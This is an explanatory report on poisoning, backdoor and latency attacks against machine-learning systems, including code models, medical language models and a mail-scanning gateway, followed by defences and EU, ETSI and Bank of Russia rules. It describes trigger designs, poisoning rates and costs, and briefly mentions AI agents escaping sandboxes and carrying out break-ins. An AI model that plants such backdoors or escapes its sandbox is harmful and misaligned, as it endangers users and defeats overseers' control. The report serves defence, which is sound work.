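Developers usually read code generated by a model before running it, but they can miss vulnerabilities. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) combined a survey of 238 developers and students with a laboratory study of 30 professional developers, who worked with tools that had learned to suggest insecure code. Developers who used a code-generation tool produced vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks. The paper attributes this to developers overlooking the threat of poisoning and to such tools encouraging them to accept suggestions without a thorough review.

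An assistant can have this effect without being poisoned. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. People may therefore review a model's suggestions least carefully when they most need to check them. Insecure suggestions are also poor evidence of an attack, because they may be ordinary mistakes.

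Both studies used models that are several years old, so the rates may be quite different today. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of their own, but that does not mean they are less vulnerable to deliberately planted flaws. Developers who have learned to trust an assistant may also check its output less.

If a company uses another model to check the code, that model could also have a backdoor. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, planted backdoors in models for several programming tasks, including one that labels code as defective or sound. Their triggers were unusual but legitimate ways of writing the same thing, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would use a `for` loop. The program behaves the same either way, so running it doesn't reveal the trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned,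 the attack success rate was often above 93%, and performance on ordinary code fell by less than 1%.

One possible defence is to have a language model rewrite all code in a standard style before the check. This disrupted only about 63% of these triggers, compared with more than 97% of older triggers that inserted odd names or useless lines.

Poisoning 5% of the training data is unrealistic for a dataset that covers much of the world's public code, but more realistic for the small dataset a company might use to fine-tune its own code reviewer. If the gateway's developers let a poisoned reviewer approve changes to the gateway, an outside contributor who knew the trigger could get a vulnerability accepted. The vulnerable code would then run with the gateway's permissions at every customer, which is much worse than the gateway delivering one malicious attachment.

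### Medical advice

A medical language model usually gives advice, so a false answer does harm only if a doctor or patient believes it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Replacing even 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5 made the resulting model more likely to repeat medical errors.

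The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, including questions from licensing exams, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores could not have detected the poisoning from them.

The fake articles cost very little to produce. The larger models in the study trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the training data was about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 fake articles. The team had generated 50,000 such articles for less than $100. An attacker would still have to get the articles into the training data, a step the researchers simulated by adding them directly.

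Alber and colleagues also tested a second check that does not learn from the web. It breaks the model's answer into simple claims, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and looks for each claim in a database of 416,302 relationships taken from medical research papers. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The check is more independent than a second model trained on the same web pages, but not fully independent, because the team used GPT-4 to extract the claims.

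The research team trained its own models, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion weights, and judged the harm by reading the text the models produced. The experiment did not involve patients or a product in clinical use. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than some descriptions of it suggest. NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers led the work, incorrectly says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4.

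An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to poison training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested 1,025 facts, and the model performed about as well as before on other medical tasks. The attacker has to replace the model file, which the owner can detect with a hash check if they have the hash of the genuine file.

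### Slow and costly outputs

An attacker can also harm a host system by making the model's answers slow or expensive to produce, without changing any of them. This works on models that do more calculations for some inputs than for others. The gateway's network does the same number of calculations for every file, but a language model does more when it writes a longer answer.

Suppose the company adds a language model that reads each document and writes a short explanation before the gateway decides. The whole check takes 10 seconds, including one second for the language model. A normal explanation is 100 tokens long, and the limit is 5,000. An attacker hides text in a document to make the model write until it reaches the limit, which takes the model 50 seconds instead of one.

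Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of such attacks, give a simple formula for the effect on the whole system:

$$A_{\text{total}}=1+f\,(A-1)$$

Here $A$ is the factor by which one step slows down, and $f$ is that step's normal share of the total time. With $A=50$ and $f=0.1$, the check takes 5.9 times as long, or 59 seconds. If the gateway times out after 30 seconds, the attack succeeds. Lowering the token limit from 5,000 to 2,000 would cut the check to 29 seconds, so it would finish in time.

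If the gateway delivers a file unchecked when the check times out, an attacker can get past the scanner by slowing the check, which is a loss of integrity. Holding the file back reduces availability instead, because slow checks can delay everybody's mail.

Even without a time limit, other people's mail is delayed if it shares a server with the attacker's documents. The normal 50,000 documents a day take one second each, which leaves 36,400 of the day's 86,400 seconds spare. Each of the attacker's documents takes 50 seconds, so about 730 of them, 1.5% of the normal volume, would use up the spare time. If the company pays per token, it also pays 50 times as much for the answer to each of those documents.

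In the survey's measured cases, too, attacks slow one step far more than the whole system. SlowTrack, an attack on self-driving cars, makes the software detect many false objects and try to track them. The tracking step became 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera system became 28.4 times slower. By the formula, tracking would normally take about 6% of the system's time. The slowdown still caused crashes in about 95% of simulated drives, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. If the car's software had responded to the delay by stopping safely, the same attack might have stranded the passengers.

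A much smaller slowdown can be serious in a system that is already busy. One attack in the survey raised demand on a shared cloud service by a factor of only 2.16. When the service was near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

Limits prevent some of this damage but can also cause damage. In a test of one system made up of several models, defences such as limited queues meant that the system either ran at very low throughput or discarded 96.7% of the data, so the attacker still made the service useless for most of its users.

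### From laboratory results to real harm

Most of these studies test one or two steps of the chain and assume the others succeed. The 92% success rate against malware detectors, for example, applies only if a developer has already collected the poisoned files. If the chance of that were 1%, the chance of misclassifying a given target would be about 0.9%. A reader who takes the published rate as the risk to a company will greatly overestimate that risk.

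Attacks also often depend on the exact model or settings. The latency survey by Gu and colleagues cites a re-evaluation in which attacks on object detectors did not transfer between model versions, sizes or datasets. The re-evaluation also concluded that one commonly attacked step could not become slow enough on a graphics processor to miss a deadline of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Another group could not reproduce the original results on "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to waste energy.

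Laboratory studies can also underestimate the risk, because researchers test a fixed attack on a few targets, while real attackers can try many companies and keep whatever works. The poisoned medical models passed the kind of test a buyer would use. The evidence for one step, the labels on VirusTotal, comes from the real service.

Most confirmed cases of harm involve other kinds of attack, such as the hijacked packages and the break-ins by AI agents. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an attack on the package for YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models. The attackers changed the code that downloads and loads models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers have also poisoned training data in practice, as with Tay and VirusTotal. However, the damage in these cases did not come from a backdoor in a model's weights.

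That may be because attackers have easier options. A hijacked package can send them passwords within minutes, whereas an attacker who poisons a training set may wait months to learn whether the attack worked. If companies secure their packages and credentials better, poisoning could become more attractive.

It may also be because a backdoor is hard to recognise after the fact. The gateway already delivers about 15 malicious files a day by mistake. If the attacker's 20 files arrived on one day and no second scanner was running, the gateway would deliver about 19 more. An investigator who found one of those 19 would see a malicious file with a low score, like the other 15. To discover the backdoor, somebody would have to suspect the author field, remove "heron-41" from it and run the file through the network again.

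## What builders and operators can do, and what the rules require

An investigator who suspected the author field would still need to know which of the gateway's 200,000 training files had taught the network to trust "heron-41", and who had supplied them. The company could answer that only if it had kept records from the start. Organisations seldom know in advance which attack they will face, so a measure that helps against several kinds is often more useful than a defence against one.

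### Records and fingerprints before training

The provenance record for each training file contains its supplier, arrival date, labeller and any later changes. It should also include a hash of the file. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 200,000 attachments take up 6.4 megabytes. Hashing the whole list gives one short fingerprint for the entire training set, which engineers can check just before each training run.

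The hash has to cover the label as well as the file, because the FLIP attack changes only labels. The company also has to prevent anyone who can edit the data from editing the list of hashes, or an insider could change the data and enter a new hash to match.

These checks catch an insider who alters stored examples and an outsider who replaces pictures on an expired domain. They miss files that were already poisoned when they arrived, and training code altered to add triggers in memory. If one contributor to a malware repository turns out to have supplied poison, the company can still use the records to find everything else that came from the same account.

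Strict checks can discard good data, such as the harmlessly resized images in LAION-400M. They also take time, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that Datasets, a popular library for downloading training data, skips comparing checksums by default to run faster. The evidence that a hash reveals a changed file is very strong, but the case for the rest of the record rests mostly on reasoning about what an investigator would need.

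### Signatures and component lists before adoption

A model's publisher can sign the file $F$ so that customers can detect a forgery. The publisher computes the file's hash $H(F)$ and uses a secret key $k_s$ to turn it into a signature $s$. The customer computes the hash again and checks it with the publisher's public key $k_p$:

$$s=\text{Sign}\big(k_s,H(F)\big),\qquad \text{Verify}\big(k_p,H(F),s\big)\in\{\text{valid},\ \text{invalid}\}$$

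A "valid" result means that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bytes. The formula does not depend on what the network does with an input. The company could sign a clean version of the gateway's network and one that reacts to "heron-41", and both signatures would be valid.

A signature therefore stops a stranger from swapping the file on a download site. It does not help if the publisher is dishonest or has unknowingly trained on poisoned data. It also fails if attackers take over the publisher's release system, as they did with LiteLLM in October.

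Publishers can also sign a statement of which data and code produced the model. A customer could fully check this statement only by repeating the training, which few can afford, and even a perfect repeat on poisoned data would produce another poisoned model. Signing takes little effort beyond protecting the key, but it achieves nothing unless customers check the signature.

A component list records everything built into a piece of software, such as base models, adapters, datasets and packages, with exact versions and hashes. It doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but when LiteLLM's maintainers announced the compromise, a company with such a list could check it for the malicious version instead of having to search its machines.

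Engineers can also set their software to install only the versions on the list, a practice called pinning. This would have protected them from October's malicious LiteLLM package, unless they had chosen to update to it while it was available. But a pinned package gets no security fixes until somebody updates the list.

Tools such as `pip-audit` and GitHub's Dependabot check a project's ordinary packages against published warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that equivalent tools for models either do not exist or are immature. Hugging Face advises developers to specify the exact revision of any model they download, but does not require it. Component lists designed for AI still record security and provenance poorly.

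More careful developers would solve only part of the problem. In the same study, 533 places in the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could let the model file run code. In 261 of them, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. The other 272 used functions that offered no such protection, so the functions' maintainers have to add it. Because many frameworks share a few functions for downloading and loading models, one fix could protect users of several frameworks.

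### Testing the version that will run

Before each release, the company should repeat its tests on the exact file and settings it is about to install. A hash of the model file doesn't cover the settings, so it would still match if an administrator raised the blocking threshold to 0.7 to stop complaints about blocked invoices. If 25 of the 970 malicious files that the network blocked in the original test scored between 0.5 and 0.7, that change would raise the miss rate from 3% to 5.5%, and about 28 malicious files would get through each day instead of 15.

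The best evidence for retesting is Kadadekar's finding that compression can weaken a model's refusals without lowering its quality score. A repeat will miss a backdoor if the test set lacks the trigger, and a corrupted test set will mislead the company a second time. (Separate suppliers and labellers for the test set reduce that risk.)

Running 10,000 attachments through the gateway every week takes almost no time. Retesting a language model can take much longer, particularly if people have to judge the answers, so engineers will be tempted to skip it after a small update.

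### Limits, checks and logs in operation

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. The gateway's neural network needs none, because it only returns a score. The program that loads the model file needs permission to read that file, but the company can run the program in an account with no network access and no stored passwords. If the file contains malicious code, that code will then have access to little worth stealing and no network connection to send it over.

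Limiting an agent's permissions works the same way whether a bad decision comes from poisoned data, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. But it cannot prevent harm that the task itself allows. A gateway, for example, has to be able to deliver attachments. An agent with narrow permissions will also have to stop and ask for help more often.

Progent's rules held up in an adaptive test, which is encouraging, but the test used only one handwritten attack. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a shared package service, so the owner has to restrict both the model and every service it can reach.

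#### A second approval

When an action is too risky to leave to a model but too useful to forbid, the company can require approval from someone who does not rely on the model's answer. For example, before changing a supplier's bank details, an employee could phone the supplier on a number already on file. This check works even if a malicious email has got past both the network and the second scanner.

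Russia's central bank recommends a narrower version in its guidance on the security of AI in finance, *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*. If AI acts automatically in a critical process such as payments, and the organisation rates the security risk as high, a person should validate the results and be able to change them.

Analysts would need almost 17 hours a day to review 500 attachments, or 1% of the gateway's daily mail, at two minutes each. The company might save money by reviewing only files that score just below 0.5, but a strong backdoor can push a malicious file's score close to zero. Reviewing everything sent to people who can approve payments would be harder to evade, though an attacker could target someone else first.

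Reviewers can also trust the model too much, as programmers using an AI assistant did in the experiment by Perry and colleagues. An analyst who sees "safe, 0.02" before opening a file may do the same, so it would be better to hide the score until the analyst has decided.

#### Logs

The Bank of Russia suggests logging each request's input, output, user, time and duration, and whether it succeeded. Its sample list omits the model's version, although the bank separately recommends recording a version at every retraining. The gateway's log should include the version, because otherwise nobody can tell which network delivered a given file.

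With such a log, the company can spot a sender who tries hundreds of variations of one file, or a document that takes 50 times as long as usual. It can also search old mail for a trigger that somebody discovers later, but only if it keeps the files themselves. If the average attachment is one megabyte, 90 days of mail takes up 4.5 terabytes. The archive is also another store of confidential data to protect. Hashes would need only 1.6 megabytes a day, but the company couldn't search them for a trigger such as "heron-41".

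Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic's transcripts recorded all four of its known break-ins, but the company found the earliest one about seven months late.

### Recovering from poisoned data

If the company learns about "heron-41", it can return to an earlier network, provided it has kept the old model files and the settings and software they need. To choose a version, engineers run a malicious file with the trigger through every saved one. The version in which the score first drops shows roughly when the backdoor arrived, and the provenance records show which files were added to the training set around that time.

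An older network misses more of the recent malware. If the miss rate rises by half a percentage point for each week of age, a network from ten weeks ago misses 8% instead of 3%, or 40 malicious files a day instead of 15. The company might do better to keep the current network and blank out the author field before scoring, if it is confident there is no other trigger. Rollback does not help if the backdoor came with the base model and every saved version has it, and it cannot undo a leak of training data.

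The company then has to train a replacement model. The Bank of Russia recommends testing for poisoning immediately after training, using data that differs from the training set. If the test detects poisoning, the organisation should clean the training set or, if it can't, mix in verified data. It should repeat this process until the test detects no poisoning.

Adding good training data counters some attacks. In the earlier one-feature example, 25 mislabelled files raised the threshold from 5 to 5.8. Adding 900 verified benign files with a mean score of 2 would lower it to 5.1, and the gateway would again block the file that scored 5.5.

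It is a poor remedy for a backdoor, because adding clean data does little to dilute a trigger, as experiments by Souly and colleagues showed. If the test set contains no triggered files, the first test will miss the backdoor and the company will stop without removing it.

A safer plan is to delete all data from the suspect source and restart training from random weights or from a copy of the network saved before the poisoning. Dey and Islam found that part of an attack can survive the cleaning, so the company should then test the new network on triggered files as well as ordinary ones.

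Retraining a small network takes little work, but the developer of a large language model might have to repeat months of work. The voting defence, which splits the training set among 1,000 small models, would reduce the work of recovery. Each file is used to train only one model, so deleting 20 poisoned files means retraining at most 20 models.

### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and change what a system does or how well it works. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

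The article does not set a maximum attack success rate. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but they could truthfully state 99.25% for a backdoored network. The article's list of attacks leaves out tampering with the test set. An employee who poisons the data may not count as a "third party", though a court might read the phrase differently.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions and differences between their legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. For example, researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, whereas Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity.

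These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Under the amended Article 113, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

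Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate cybersecurity duties under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

An ordinary mail gateway probably does not count as high-risk. But if its maker sells it in the EU as a software product, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, will generally apply. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*, but its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents has applied since 11 September 2026.

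If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the law also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers them. A manufacturer that never considered poisoned data should not expect its declaration to establish compliance on that point.

### Standards and official advice

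ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) is a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including deep neural networks. Its 13 principles cover the whole life of a system, from design to disposal, and include protecting the supply chain, documenting data and models, and monitoring the system's behaviour. An earlier version from April 2025 divided the principles into 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025).

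National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption does not make it law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A customer can still bind a supplier to it by contract.

Organisations are not legally required to follow the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues. It describes attacks and defences but does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used.

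In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. This guidance, also non-binding, recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing trusted versions of a dataset.

The Bank of Russia's recommendations are also worded as advice. The bank announced them on 16 June 2026 in *AI security in finance* (2026), describing them as its first document to systematise the risks of adopting AI. They go further than Article 15 in one respect, by treating changes to test data as a form of poisoning. They recommend storing test data separately from training data, with restricted access to each.

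The recommendations also cover what financial firms should look for in a supplier, such as a list of software components, a record of data sources and regular reports on attempts to break in. The contract should make the supplier liable for security failures and require it to report incidents promptly. A bank could use much of this as a checklist for buying a model, but the recommendations include no figures on how well any measure works.

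### Is ordinary software security enough?

One view is that ordinary software security, such as access control, pinned packages, restricted accounts and logs, covers most of the risk if applied properly. Most confirmed harm so far has come through hijacked packages, stolen credentials and badly isolated test environments, which these measures address. A company that has not secured its passwords would gain little from a certified defence against poisoning.

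ETSI classifies AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, which seems to support this view. But its standard distinguishes AI from traditional software and combines existing good practice with new measures.

The opposing view is that learned behaviour needs methods of assurance that do not yet exist. Vassilev and colleagues say that machine learning's reliance on data and statistics exposes it to attacks that traditional software does not face. A company can control access to every file and still unknowingly collect a poisoned sample and train on it. No signature or component list will reveal the resulting backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Because backdoors are so hard to recognise, the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

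The options for builders and operators depend largely on whether the host system can be made safe without trusting the model. For payments it often can, because the company can check them by phoning the supplier, whatever the network's score. A fixed rule is enough to block executable programs. Malicious PDFs are harder to block without the model, because the company bought a neural network to catch those its rules could not recognise.
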